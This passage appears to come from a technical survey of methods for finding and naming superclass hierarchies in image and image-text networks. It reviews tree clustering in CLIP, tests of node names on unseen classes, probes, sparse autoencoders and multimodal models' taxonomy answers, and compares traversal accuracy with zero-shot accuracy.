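The name can be wrong even as a summary of the list. In Wang and Paschke's tree for 200 bird species, the path to the belted kingfisher runs through "Songbirds & Passerines" and then "Colorful and Varied Perching Birds". Kingfishers are not passerines, the order that includes songbirds. The trees in their main comparisons have only four inner nodes each, so the groups are large and a short name is likely to describe most members but not all.

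Their system also shows that a node's name can have little to do with what drives its decisions. Each node has its own set of phrases and chooses a branch by applying trained weights to the picture's similarity to those phrases. For a photograph of a weightlifter performing the clean and jerk, the top node chose the branch "Personal Actions and Instrument Play" with a probability of 98.85%. The highest-scoring phrases were about a standing musician's posture, a padded weightlifting bench and a child-sized cleaning tool. Wang and Paschke suspect that the cleaning tool came from the word "clean" in the name of the lift. The prediction was correct, but neither the branch's name nor most of these phrases explain why.

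Phrases can help to classify pictures even if they mean nothing. Wang and Paschke made phrases from one to five random dictionary words, then trained a classifier without a tree on the similarity scores between CIFAR-10 pictures and 60 of these phrases. It reached 89.20% accuracy, against about 91% with phrases chosen for their meaning. The version with a tree depended more on meaning. Its accuracy fell from 91.59% to 76.46% with random phrases, which is still far above the 10% expected from guessing. A useful similarity score is therefore not enough to show that a phrase describes a picture.

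### Why a name can be wrong

A strange name has three possible causes. The group's members may share nothing that a word could express, the method may have missed a suitable word in the concept bank, or the bank may not contain one. The first problem calls for a closer look at the network or the clustering, while the other two are problems with the naming.

Keser and colleagues found an odd name in a tree from the CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, the weakest of the three they tested. The tree's first decision was whether the object was a "vehicle", and its next was whether it was "meat". They took this as a sign that the tree's decisions did not resemble human reasoning. But an odd name alone doesn't establish that the group was bad. If the group consisted of animals, "meat" could have entered the pool because ConceptNet links one of them to it.

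There is separate evidence that this tree was poor. It classified only about 46% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 70% when Keser and colleagues compared the same pictures directly with the class names. Since the names do not determine the path through the tree, the groups or their averaged vectors must also have been flawed. The researchers built this tree from bare class names. When they put "a photo of a" before each name, the same model's best tree reached 67%, so the wording of the input caused at least part of the problem.

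The second odd name is "avifaunal", which Schwalbe and colleagues' method gave to the pair of bird and deer in SigLIP's image tree. The word means "relating to the birds of a region", so it fits bird but not deer. If shared scenery explains the pair, *woodland* would have been a better name. WordNet contains that word, so the problem probably isn't a gap in the bank. A bad match is more plausible, but bird and deer may also have been just the closest of the classes left over, with no common feature worth naming.

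Bad matches are a greater risk in trees built from images, because the group vectors come from the image encoder and the names from the text encoder. The large differences between text trees and image trees suggest that the gap between text and image vectors varies, and a varying gap, unlike a constant one, can change which word is nearest to a group. Uncommon words are another risk, because a network that places them badly can put them next to the wrong group. When Keser and colleagues added parent names to the class phrases, CLIP mostly misclassified the classes whose parents had technical names such as "non-mammalian vertebrate".

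A researcher can separate the causes of an odd name by listing the ten words nearest the group's vector, with their distances. Often a suitable name is just behind the odd one, which points to a bad match. If the list has no suitable word, the researcher can propose one and embed it. If it comes out nearest, the word bank was incomplete. If neither the listed words nor the researcher's proposals come close to the group's vector, the most likely cause is the group itself.

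An incomplete concept bank does more harm when the name it yields looks right. Suppose a network groups cats and dogs because both appear indoors, but the bank contains only biological terms. The nearest term might be *carnivore*, which is true of both animals, so a researcher would have little reason to question it. Even careful matching cannot reveal a grouping by background if every term is biological, so the bank also needs words for places, materials, colours and shapes.

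Adding *indoor* to the bank does not show which name is right either. The average of the cat and dog vectors is probably fairly close to both *indoor* and *carnivore*, and a small difference in distance might reflect how often each word appears in captions. To find out, the researcher has to consider cases where the two names lead to different predictions, such as a wolf, which is a carnivore that lives outdoors, or a hamster, which is an indoor animal but not a carnivore.

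### Testing a name on unseen classes

Wan and colleagues devised a test that uses such cases. It has four steps:

1. State a meaning for the node, such as "this node separates animals from vehicles". The meaning can come from WordNet or from looking at the members.
2. Collect pictures of classes that played no part in training and to which the stated meaning applies. Elephant is a suitable class if the network never had it as a label.
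3. Pass each picture through the node and record which branch it takes.
4. Count the share of pictures that take the predicted branch. If the share is low, start again with another meaning.

The test works because the group was formed without the new classes. The name *animal* implies that elephants should also belong to the group, which a summary of the list "bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse" would not. If elephants are grouped with the vehicles instead, the name is wrong or at least too broad.

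Wan and colleagues first tried the test on the top node of the tree from their better CIFAR-10 network, using pictures from CIFAR-100. The node sent between 80% and 95% of the pictures of unseen animals and vehicles down the predicted branch. They reported results for both sides of the split, which matters because a node that sent everything to *animal* would score perfectly if tested only on animals.

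They then took a smaller network that they had trained to fit its tree and tested four of its nodes on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. For comparison, they used an ordinary network of the same design to classify each photograph as one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and checked whether that class belonged to the right superclass.

| Stated meaning of the node | Test classes | Ordinary network | Node of the tree-trained network |
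|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% |

The node did better in every row, but only the first row is a fair comparison. Every CIFAR-10 class is either an animal or a vehicle, so both networks' answers had to fall into one of those two groups. In the other three rows, the node still had only two options, while the ordinary network could output a class that belonged to neither group. In the test of carnivores and ungulates, for example, the ordinary network could classify a wolf as a truck, which counted as an error that the node could not make. Part of the 16-point difference in that row may come from the node having fewer options.

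Even 74.79% is hard to interpret without knowing how many test classes were on each side of the split. If 60 of the 71 classes were animals, with the same number of pictures in each class, a node that always chose *animal* would score about 85%. The results should therefore include the accuracy for each side separately, or the average of the two.

The second row shows a poor pair of names failing the test. Every placental mammal is a vertebrate, so the two names overlap. They probably arose because one branch held cat, dog, deer and horse, while the other held bird and frog, whose most specific common term in WordNet is *vertebrate*. The result of 54.89% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give if the two sides were equally large. With the names "mammal" and "other vertebrate", each animal would at least have clearly belonged to one side.

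### Nodes that respond to the setting

A node can split the classes by context instead of by the object in the foreground. Wan and colleagues give "underwater" and "on land" as an example, though they report no score for that meaning. Their clearest evidence of reliance on context comes from photographs of the seashore, which they passed through the CIFAR-10 tree. The tree put 88% of them in a group that they describe as vehicles with a blue context, and it classified most of those as *ship*, although the pictures showed no ship.

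This result does not contradict the high score for *animal or vehicle* on CIFAR-100, because a node can send nearly all vehicles the right way and still send empty blue scenes with them. Pictures of vehicles can't reveal this, since a bus belongs in the group whether its name is "vehicle" or "vehicle or stretch of water". The researcher also needs pictures that would belong in the group under one name but not the other. For example, whales at sea and tractors in a field could separate *vehicle* from *blue background*. A node that responds to vehicles should send the tractors to the vehicle side and the whales to the other, and a node that responds to blue backgrounds should do the reverse.

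About 90% of teddy bear photographs went to *animal*, and the largest share, 30%, went to *dog*. Wan and colleagues see this as generalisation to stuffed animals and attribute the large share at *dog* to similar colour and texture. By the strict definition of a superclass, the *animal* node was wrong, because a teddy bear is not an animal. "Looks like a furry animal" describes the node's behaviour better, which matters to an engineer who needs to distinguish living animals from objects.

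Wan and colleagues also looked for the ImageNet pictures whose embeddings were most similar to a node's vector. In the tree-trained network, these included sea creatures, absent from CIFAR-10, for the *animal* node and trains for the *motor vehicle* node. In the ordinary network, the pictures mostly resembled the classes it was trained on. Looking at such pictures is a quick way to think of a name or a rival name to check with the four-step test.

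### From the node to the original network

A good score shows that the name predicts which branch new pictures take, which neither the nearest word nor a language model's summary can show. The test can rule out a name that merely sounds right, though it cannot single out one correct name. If the alternative is *vehicle*, then *animal*, *natural thing* and *thing without wheels* all predict the same branch for an elephant. Pictures of mushrooms would help to separate *animal* from *natural thing*.

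The score is weaker evidence about the network from which the researchers built the tree. Wan and colleagues trained the network in the second experiment to make good decisions at the nodes, so its results partly reflect that training. The ordinary network, without that training, put 66.08% of the pictures on the right side of *animal or vehicle*, and it did so by choosing a single class rather than deciding between the two superclasses.

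A node can also pass the test when the network has no general representation of animals, because the node's score is the average of its subclasses' scores. Suppose an elephant picture gets a score of 9 for horse, 1 for each of the other five animals and 2 for each of the four vehicles. The average is about 2.3 for the animals and 2 for the vehicles, so the picture goes to *animal*, as predicted, but only because of its high score for horse. The other five animals all scored lower than every vehicle.

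A researcher can check whether elephants go to *animal* only because they resemble horses, the most similar subclass, by leaving horse out of the average. If elephants still go to *animal*, resemblance to that one subclass does not explain the result. If they go to *vehicle*, the name *animal* was too broad for the node.

For CLIP, "unseen" can only mean that a class played no part in building the tree, because CLIP's training pictures almost certainly include elephants. The test then measures whether the average of six animals also works for a seventh, not whether the network can handle something new. Keser and colleagues propose measuring how often a tree assigns novel classes to the correct parent, and suggest blended cases such as a cat with a wheel as a walking aid, but they leave the experiments to future work.

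## Other ways to find superclasses

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two classes contains the other. The similarity of *cat* to *animal* equals that of *animal* to *cat*, although every cat is an animal and most animals are not cats. Clustering avoids this problem by building each parent from its children, which places the parent above them. The problem returns when a researcher names the parent, because a candidate name is another point in the space. That is how one-to-one matching could put *animal* below *mammal*. High similarity also does not distinguish a superclass from a neighbour, since *cat* may lie closer to *dog* than to *animal*.

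Other methods look for the direction itself by measuring it in the embedding space, inferring it from which parts of a representation are active together, or asking a model that can answer in text.

### Distance from an empty caption

In *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2024) obtain a direction by adding a third point. They expect contrastive training to place general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out, because a general concept such as *animal* has to be close to dogs, zebras and fish. They call the centre the root and use the network's embedding of an empty caption for it, since an empty caption could go with almost any picture.

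With r for the root, they take two measurements:

- The distance of an embedding e from the root, ‖e − r‖, indicates how specific a concept is.
- The exterior angle from e to e′ is the angle between the directions e − r and e′ − e. A small angle suggests that e′ is a kind of e.

Suppose the root lies at (0, 0) in a plane, *animal* at (1, 0) and *cat* at (2, 0.5). The exterior angle from *animal* to *cat* is 27°, because the path continues outward with a slight turn. From *cat* to *animal* it is 167°, because the path turns back towards the root. If *truck* lies at (0, 2), the angle from *animal* to *truck* is 117°. The measure therefore ranks "a cat is an animal" above both "an animal is a cat" and "a truck is an animal".

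An older method, the entailment cone, turns the angle into a yes-or-no test. It draws a cone outward from each concept and counts everything inside as a kind of that concept. The cones narrow with distance from the root so that the relation is transitive, meaning that if a black cat is a cat and a cat is an animal, a black cat is an animal. CLIP was not trained to produce such cones, so Alper and Averbuch-Elor drop them and use the angle as a score, which does not guarantee transitivity.

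To test the idea, the researchers built HierarCaps, a dataset in which each picture has four captions running from general to specific, such as "animal", "goat", "goat on island" and "a goat eating leaves of a lemon tree on the island". Language models wrote the three shorter captions in each series, and the researchers checked and corrected 1,000 series by hand for the test.

In the smaller of two CLIP models from OpenAI, the distance from the root had an average Kendall correlation of 0.89 with the correct order of the captions. Roughly 19 of every 20 pairs of captions were therefore in the right order, compared with half by chance. Finding the captions was much harder than ordering them. A search through all the test captions for those that belonged to a picture, moving outward from the root, recovered 36% of the correct ones, and only 14% of the captions it retrieved were correct.

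Caption length could also explain the ordering result, since specific captions are usually longer, and a long caption may lie further from an empty one for that reason alone. Alper and Averbuch-Elor repeated the test on captions whose first two levels had equally many words, and again on captions whose last two levels had similar lengths. The scores changed by less than 0.015. However, they ran this check on a version of CLIP that they had trained further on HierarCaps, and each subset matched the length of only one pair of levels. In another of their experiments, a text encoder that started from random weights and was trained only on HierarCaps reached 0.93 on the ordering, so a network can do well on it with little knowledge of what words mean.

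Testing single words avoids most of the difficulty. The HyperLex dataset scores pairs of words by how far one is a kind of the other. The exterior angle had a rank correlation of 0.44 with those scores in the smaller CLIP model, compared with 0.11 in the encoder that started from random weights. Methods designed for this task and trained on suitable data reach up to 0.69. CLIP's score is good evidence that its text embeddings contain some information about direction, but far too little to build a reliable taxonomy.

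The result also varies sharply between networks. The largest of the five models, a version of OpenCLIP with 986 million parameters, classified CIFAR-100 pictures best but scored only 0.06 on HyperLex. Either its word embeddings have almost no general-to-specific direction, or the empty caption is a poor root for that model. Further training on HierarCaps raised the score to 0.37. Such training improved nearly all the hierarchy scores, but a score obtained after it is weak evidence of what the original network had formed without help.

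For pictures, the researchers used BREEDS, a set of ImageNet photographs that each have a broad label, such as *stringed instrument*, and a narrow one, such as *banjo*. They scored pairs of labels by the labels' similarity to the picture and the angle between the two labels. The smaller CLIP model ranked the correct pair, with the labels in the correct order, first for 22% of the pictures and in the top five for 50%. Putting both labels into one phrase, such as "a picture of a banjo, a type of stringed instrument", gave results near chance.

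The method produces a chain of descriptions for each picture instead of a tree over a set of classes, which Alper and Averbuch-Elor list as a limitation. A researcher with a clustered tree could still check its names by measuring how far each one lies from the empty caption, which serves as the root. If *animal* lies closer to the empty caption than *mammal* does, a tree with *animal* below *mammal* probably has the two names swapped.

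### Probes trained on known pairs

If the direction is present but faint, one can train a small model, called a probe, to bring it out. The probe takes the embeddings of a trained network as input, and training it does not change the network.

*Peeling the Matryoshka* (Kim and Joe, 2026) applies a probe to text embeddings made for search, where a query and a relevant document should lie close together. These are called Matryoshka embeddings, after the Russian nesting dolls, because they are trained so that every beginning of the vector is usable by itself. The first 64 of 768 numbers, for example, already form a rough embedding. Kim and Joe suspected that the early numbers carry broad distinctions and the later ones finer detail.

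Their probe multiplies an embedding by a matrix, adds a constant vector and replaces negative results with 0 to produce 128 numbers. Training pushes these numbers towards an order embedding, in which a parent's value is no larger than its child's in any position. If each position is seen as a requirement, a cat meets every requirement for being an animal and some further ones.

The violation score measures how badly a pair breaks the rule. If fₖ(p) is the value of concept p in position k, then

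v(p, c) = Σₖ max(0, fₖ(p) − fₖ(c))².

Suppose each vector has two positions, with *animal* at (1, 1), *cat* at (2, 3) and *truck* at (0, 4). Treating *animal* as the parent of *cat* gives a violation of 0, while treating *cat* as the parent of *animal* gives 1² + 2² = 5. Treating *animal* as the parent of *truck* gives 1. The violation depends on which class is treated as the parent because it counts only the positions where the supposed parent is larger.

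The researchers trained the probe on 80% of the 14,673 links in a taxonomy of 8,033 Wikipedia categories. They then computed violations between the concepts, found the tree with the lowest total violation, and added low-violation links so that a concept could have several parents. The result scored 0.885 out of 1 on a measure that compares the neighbourhoods of concepts in the two graphs. The same probe scored 0.931 on 61 subject categories from a repository of scientific papers, though it had not been trained on any links between them.

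The results for individual links are weaker. Only 11% of the predicted Wikipedia links were in the reference taxonomy, and the predictions covered only 11% of the reference links, even though most of those had been in the training data. For the scientific categories, the probe found 18 of 60 links. The gap arises partly because the neighbourhood measure is lenient and the probe starts with the correct list of concepts. The order rule may also contribute, because *science* and *mathematics* can both have zero violation as parents of *algebra*, in which case the score does not favour the nearer one.

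Since the probe learns from known is-a pairs, it might be supplying the hierarchy instead of finding it. Kim and Joe argue that the structure was already there, based on controls that involve no trained probe. For each concept, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours shared its category. In three different embedding models, the count was higher with the first numbers of the embedding than with the same quantity of numbers drawn at random or taken from the end. This shows that the early numbers are more informative, but it is weak evidence for an order from general to specific, because the training method aims to make them more informative and any sensible labels might show the same advantage.

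A more relevant check, reported in the paper's appendix, applied a measure of generality to the raw embeddings. It picked out the more general of two concepts in 69.1% of parent-child pairs and in 91.3% of pairs at least two levels apart. For siblings, where neither is more general, it scored 50.0%, as expected. The embeddings therefore contain a rough scale of generality. However, the rule that a parent has smaller values in every position held no better than chance on the raw embeddings, so that part of the structure comes from the probe.

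A missing control is to train the same probe on scrambled links, such as *algebra* under *furniture*, and test how well it reproduces scrambled links left out of training. A high score would show that the probe can impose an arbitrary hierarchy. The good result on the scientific categories makes it less likely that this fully explains the results, but there are only 61 of those categories. Withholding whole concepts from training would also help. Kim and Joe withheld individual links, so a category in the test could have appeared as a parent many times in training.

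The hierarchy also depends on how much of the vector the researcher keeps. Trees built from different vector lengths shared less than 18% of their links, and 99% of the concepts changed parents at least once between the shortest and longest versions. The method has so far been used only on text, and it is not yet known whether it would work on the embeddings of an image-and-text network.

### Broad and narrow features

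A sparse autoencoder needs no list of is-a pairs. It rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. For an embedding x, a common version computes

a = the k largest entries of ReLU(Wx + c), with all others set to 0,
x̂ = Da + b,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each entry of a is the strength of one feature, and each column of D is that feature's direction in the embedding space. Training adjusts W, D, b and c until x̂ is close to x. Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to find.

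The pictures that activate two features can show which feature is the superclass of the other. Suppose a bird feature is active for 100 pictures, and a chicken feature is active for 10 of those and no others. The bird feature is active whenever the chicken feature is, but not the other way around, so *bird* must be the superclass.

The limit on active features works against this arrangement. A chicken takes up two places if "bird" and "what distinguishes chickens" are separate features, but only one if a single feature combines both directions. Training therefore tends to add the bird direction to the chicken feature and leave the bird feature inactive on chickens, which researchers call absorption. The bird feature then appears to mean "bird other than a chicken", and the link between the two features no longer shows in their activity.

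Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out what a good hierarchy of features would require and tested six kinds of autoencoder against it. Here are their requirements, applied to a feature for birds and one for chickens:

| Requirement | Meaning for *bird* and *chicken* |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each feature is active for pictures that have something recognisable in common. |
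| Abstractness | The pictures for *bird* vary more than those for *chicken*. |
| Sibling similarity | *Chicken* resembles the other children of *bird*. |
| Activation implication | When *chicken* is active, so is *bird*. |
| Activation dominance | *Bird* is usually at least as strong as *chicken*. |
| Frequent refinement | When *bird* is active, at least one of its children often is too. |
| Conditional correlation | *Bird* gets stronger as its active children do. |

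They trained the autoencoders on embeddings of captioned web pictures from three networks: CLIP, the image encoder DINOv2, which learned without text, and Gemma-4 E2B, a small multimodal model from Google. Each dictionary had about 6,100 features, and they kept the 64 strongest for each input. To build a hierarchy, they linked a parent to a child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, giving more weight to cases where the child was strongly active. They then removed very small groups, features with too many children, and links that skipped a level. The H-SAE autoencoder did not need this procedure because its design fixes which feature belongs under which.

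The table gives the size of the hierarchies for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

| Autoencoder | How its design could encourage a hierarchy | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | No special provision | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | Groups of features with different penalties for being active | 974 | 3 |
| ArchMSAE | Small dictionaries nested in larger ones | 1,012 | 2 |
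| ActMSAE | Several limits on the number of active features at once | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | Chooses features one at a time to explain what is left | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 361 parents with 16 children each | 6,137 | 0 |

The ordinary TopK autoencoder did reasonably well. About a third of its features fit into the hierarchy, children were mostly more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar to one another. But parents were often active without any of their children, and the activation strengths of parents and children were not correlated. ActMSAE did better on most of the activity measures, and for CLIP it was the only one with a substantial number of features below the second level.

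H-SAE shows that a built-in tree is not enough. Its parents and children were active together as intended, but many of the child features had no recognisable meaning, and children were typically less specific than their parents. One parent stood for kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection with either. MP-SAE failed for the opposite reason. After selecting a feature, it fits only what that feature leaves unexplained, so similar features are rarely active together and the 90% rule has nothing to link.

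Absorption also occurred in a milder form, in which parent and child were both active but the parent was often weaker when the child was stronger. Every autoencoder had a substantial number of groups in which parent and child activations were negatively correlated. The results were similar for all three networks, so Grandien and colleagues attribute absorption more to how autoencoders are trained than to the embeddings. They suggest allowing more features to be active, even if this reduces sparsity.

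ActMSAE's hierarchy may be shallower than its number of levels suggests. Its features became clearly more specific from the first level to the second, but hardly any more so below that. For CLIP, around 1,700 features were active together with their closest sibling in more than half of the cases where either was active, so some of the lower levels may consist of near-duplicates. The good scores for activation implication are unsurprising, since the 90% rule selects links on almost the same basis.

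One group that the method found in CLIP contained several kinds of bird, with chickens divided further into roosters, hens and eggs. It also contained angels, presumably because of their wings. Another feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which look different but share the word "pool" in English captions. In a worse case, the automatic naming method chose "asheville" for a feature mostly about birds in flight. That feature's children included pictures of the moon and of plants.

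These groups are also looser than superclasses. Grandien and colleagues count a tennis racket as a refinement of tennis, because a racket makes tennis likely, but a racket is not a kind of tennis. By the same logic, a sofa feature could come under one for living rooms. The 90% rule finds any feature that regularly accompanies a narrower one, so a person has to pick out the true superclasses. The method also doesn't start from the user's subclasses. To find a superclass of cat and dog, the researcher would have to run pictures of both through the autoencoder and look for broad features active for most of them. A possible advantage is that researchers can edit a single feature and observe the effect on the network's output.

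### Asking at every level

A more direct method, for a multimodal model that answers in text, is to show it a picture and ask which larger class the object belongs to. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) did this in *The LLM Bottleneck* with about a million multiple-choice questions from six taxonomies. For a photograph of an anemone fish, for example, they would ask for the species and, in separate questions, for each larger class above it. Each question had four options from the same level of the taxonomy. The three wrong options were the labels closest to the picture in SigLIP's embedding space, which made them hard to rule out.

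The main score is the share of pictures for which a model answers correctly at every level. If picture i has Lᵢ levels and there are N pictures, the score is

(1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ [the answer for picture i at level j is correct],

where j runs from 1 to Lᵢ and the bracket is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. One mistake anywhere makes the product 0. The score can therefore never exceed the accuracy at the most specific level. It is also severe with deep taxonomies. A model that was right 90% of the time at each of six levels, with unrelated errors, would get the whole path right for only 53% of the pictures.

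Here are the results, in percent, for the largest open model in the study, Qwen2.5-VL-72B from Alibaba, and for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Taxonomy | Qwen, most specific level | Qwen, whole path | GPT-4o, most specific level | GPT-4o, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species (iNaturalist) | 54.20 | 35.73 | 63.79 | 42.95 |
| Plant species (iNaturalist) | 55.00 | 32.82 | 62.95 | 35.53 |
| Artifacts (ImageNet) | 85.61 | 21.08 | 86.05 | 27.57 |
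| Animals (ImageNet) | 80.52 | 64.08 | 85.50 | 67.69 |
| Bird species (CUB-200) | 75.04 | 66.36 | 87.25 | 81.96 |

The models often gave contradictory answers, such as the right fish together with a larger class that contains no fish. On artifacts, Qwen got the whole path right for only a quarter of the objects it had identified correctly. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

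Tan and colleagues then looked for the source of the errors in the open models, which consist of an image encoder, a connecting part called a projector, and a language model. They trained simple classifiers, one per level, on the picture's representation after the encoder, after the projector and at the end of the language model. On birds and plants, these classifiers were more accurate and more consistent than the full answers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and about equally good at all three points. The information needed to tell the larger classes apart was evidently present throughout. But the classifiers, like the order-embedding probe, learned the larger classes from labels, so their success does not show that the network had grouped the species that way itself.

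Tan and colleagues then replaced each picture with the name of the object and asked the language model alone, for instance, which order a blue jay belongs to. The language model of Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the whole path right for only 64% of the bird species. Given pictures, the full model had got the path right for 67% of the birds whose species it had identified correctly. The two figures are close, as one would expect if the language model were what limited the full model. Across the taxonomies, success with names correlated strongly with success with pictures, at between 0.86 and 0.91 for the four open models tested this way, though each correlation was calculated from only a handful of taxonomies.

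The original language models, before they were connected to an image encoder, were usually worse than the versions trained on pictures, so that training had not damaged them. Tan and colleagues conclude that open language models lack knowledge of taxonomies, and that this limits the combined system.

Some of Tan and colleagues' results suggest that "lack of knowledge" may be the wrong description. Simple classifiers could read the larger classes almost perfectly from the language model's representation of a plant's name, and they say that the model encodes this structure but fails to decode it. They also put the complete bird taxonomy into the question, which helped little. If the models had only been missing the facts, supplying them should have helped a lot.

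GPT-4o doesn't fit the explanation either. It got 96.85% of the animal paths right when given names, but only 42.95% when given pictures. Even when it identified the animal correctly, it made an error higher up the path a third of the time. Some of those identifications must have been lucky guesses among four options, but the gap suggests that GPT-4o does not reliably identify the species first and then recall its order. Tan and colleagues accept that its bottleneck must lie elsewhere.

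The taxonomy may be partly responsible for the errors on artifacts. GPT-4o got only 42.31% of artifact paths right from names alone, compared with 89.56% for ImageNet animals. WordNet puts many everyday objects under unfamiliar headings such as *instrumentality*, and a model can fail to choose that heading for a hammer even if it can correctly describe what a hammer is.

Further training on plant questions modestly raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's whole-path score on plants, from 17.67% to 29.34% with pictures and from 64.21% to 84.87% with names. Tan and colleagues take the larger gain with names as more evidence for the bottleneck, although on birds the gain with pictures was very slightly larger.

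A wrong answer about a superclass is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because an observer may be able to read the superclass from the representation even when the model's text contradicts it. A right answer is also weak evidence, because the language model may have supplied the superclass without using the picture.

### Withholding the superclass

Xu and colleagues tested that last possibility in the experiment with koalas and other everyday categories. They used DINOv2 as the image encoder and small versions of Qwen3 as the language models, and trained only the projector. They use the term "cross-modal taxonomic generalisation" for recognising a superclass in pictures after seeing only subclass labels for them.

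Superclasses were withheld from the system in two ways. One was to remove individual connections, so that the system might see crows labelled as birds but never parrots labelled as birds. The other was to remove entire superclasses, from 10 of the 53 up to all of them. In both cases the system recognised the withheld superclasses better than chance, however many connections or superclasses were removed.

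A comparison with untrained language models confirms that the knowledge came from text. When Xu and colleagues replaced the language model's learned representations with random ones, the system still learned to recognise the subclasses in new pictures, but its accuracy on superclasses fell close to chance when they withheld all the superclasses. Using an image encoder trained on captions made no significant difference.

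That seems to conflict with the conclusion of Tan and colleagues because the two tests measure different things. Xu and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions using everyday words such as *bird* and *vehicle*, and looked for performance above chance. A model can pass that test and still fail to choose the right order, family and genus of a bird from sets of similar options.

Superclasses were easier to recognise when their pictures resembled one another, while the language model's score on the same superclass in a text-only test made no detectable difference. In a small follow-up, the researchers swapped the pictures of entire superclasses, so that the names of birds went with pictures of school supplies, for example. The average score for superclasses fell from 57.5 to 51.5, which was not a significant drop and was still well above the chance level of 34.7. So the system could apply a superclass's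 name to pictures of something else, as long as the pictures paired with the subclass names resembled one another. Recognising a superclass in this setting therefore requires no visual knowledge of what its members have in common beyond the resemblance of the training pictures.

### What each method needs beforehand

The methods differ in how much of the hierarchy the researcher has to put in.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | Source of the direction |
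|---|---|---|
| Exterior angle | Candidate words or captions, and a root | Position relative to the root |
| Order-embedding probe | A list of concepts and thousands of known is-a links | The known links, helped by a scale of generality in the embeddings |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large collection of pictures and a threshold for linking features | Which features are active whenever others are |
| Questions at every level | A complete taxonomy with the correct answers | The taxonomy |
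| Questions with superclasses withheld | Subclass labels for training, and superclass labels for the test | The language model's training on text |

Clustering needs only the list of subclasses, plus a bank of words if the groups are to have names. The exterior angle needs little more, so it is the easiest to combine with clustering. An order-embedding probe makes sense when a taxonomy exists for one field and the user wants to extend it to another. It is unnecessary when the user already has the links for the classes at hand.

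Questions can only confirm or reject a superclass that someone has thought of. A questionnaire built on biological ranks would never reveal a grouping by indoor settings, and a prepared taxonomy would miss a grouping like that of billiard tables with swimming pools. A sparse autoencoder might find such groupings, because nobody has to name the features in advance. However, this method requires a large collection of pictures, and someone has to sort through several thousand features, many of which have no clear meaning.

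## Comparing the tree with the network's predictions and mistakes

A tree of subclasses can also work as a classifier. If the tree captures how the network separates the subclasses, sorting a picture down the tree should lead to the class the network would choose. Researchers can check this on ordinary test pictures. They can also look at the network's mistakes to see whether it mostly confuses classes in the same group.

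### Sorting a picture down the tree

Tree traversal starts at the root and compares the picture's embedding with the vector of each child. It moves to the closest child and repeats the comparison until it reaches a leaf. Wan et al. used this procedure with ordinary classifiers, and Keser et al. and Schwalbe et al. use it with CLIP and similar models. Direct zero-shot classification gives only an answer such as *cat*, while traversal also gives the path to it, such as *animal*, *mammal*, *cat*.

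Direct comparison and traversal can give different answers, as in the five-class example. With horse at 50°, the parent of the animals lies at 32.5° and the parent of the vehicles at 97.5°. A picture at 67° is 17° from horse and 23° from car, so direct comparison classifies it as a horse. But it is 34.5° from the animals' parent and 30.5° from the vehicles' parent, so traversal chooses the vehicles and then classifies it as a car.

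Direct comparison switches from horse to car at 70°, halfway between those two classes. Traversal switches at 65°, halfway between the two parents, so the methods give different answers for every picture between 65° and 70°. They also differ between 32.5° and 35°, where direct comparison gives dog and traversal gives horse, though both are animals.

Some of horse's pictures go to the vehicles because horse lies at the edge of its group and the group's parent is closer to cat and dog. The number depends on how the researcher computes the parent. Giving all three animals equal weight moves their parent to 26.5° and the boundary to 62°, so even more pictures on the horse's side go to the vehicles.

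Schwalbe and colleagues point out that traversal sometimes gives the better answer. In a tree with many animals and few vehicles, a picture of a coach might lie closest to *horse*, yet traversal could still send it to the vehicles. That would help someone who wants correct labels, but every disagreement makes the tree a worse explanation of the network's own answers.

The path can also help people notice mistakes, though the evidence is modest. Wan and colleagues showed people three pictures, one of which the model had misclassified, and asked them to find the mistake. People who saw the path without its final step chose correctly in 237 of 600 responses. Those who saw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an answer, did so in 87. Guessing would give about 200 correct responses, so people who saw the path did only slightly better than chance. About 37% of the tree's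 errors occurred at the final step, so people could not have spotted those from the path they were shown.

### The faithfulness ratio

To measure how well a tree reproduces the network's behaviour, both groups of researchers use the same ratio:

faithfulness = accuracy of tree traversal / accuracy of direct zero-shot classification.

Keser and colleagues call this measure fidelity. They computed it for three CLIP models on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using two wordings for the class phrases.

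| Class phrase | Measure | ResNet-50 encoder | ViT-B/32 encoder | ViT-L/14 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare class name | Direct accuracy | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Bare class name | Tree accuracy | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Bare class name | Faithfulness | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| "A photo of a …" | Direct accuracy | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| "A photo of a …" | Tree accuracy | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| "A photo of a …" | Faithfulness | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

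For the ResNet-50 model, the longer phrase improved the tree but hardly changed direct accuracy. So class vectors that are good enough for direct comparison can still produce a bad tree. The ratios may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same scores to choose their clustering settings.

They also built trees from a few example pictures of each class instead of phrases:

| Image encoder | Tree from 1 picture per class | 5 pictures | 10 pictures | Tree from phrases |
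|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

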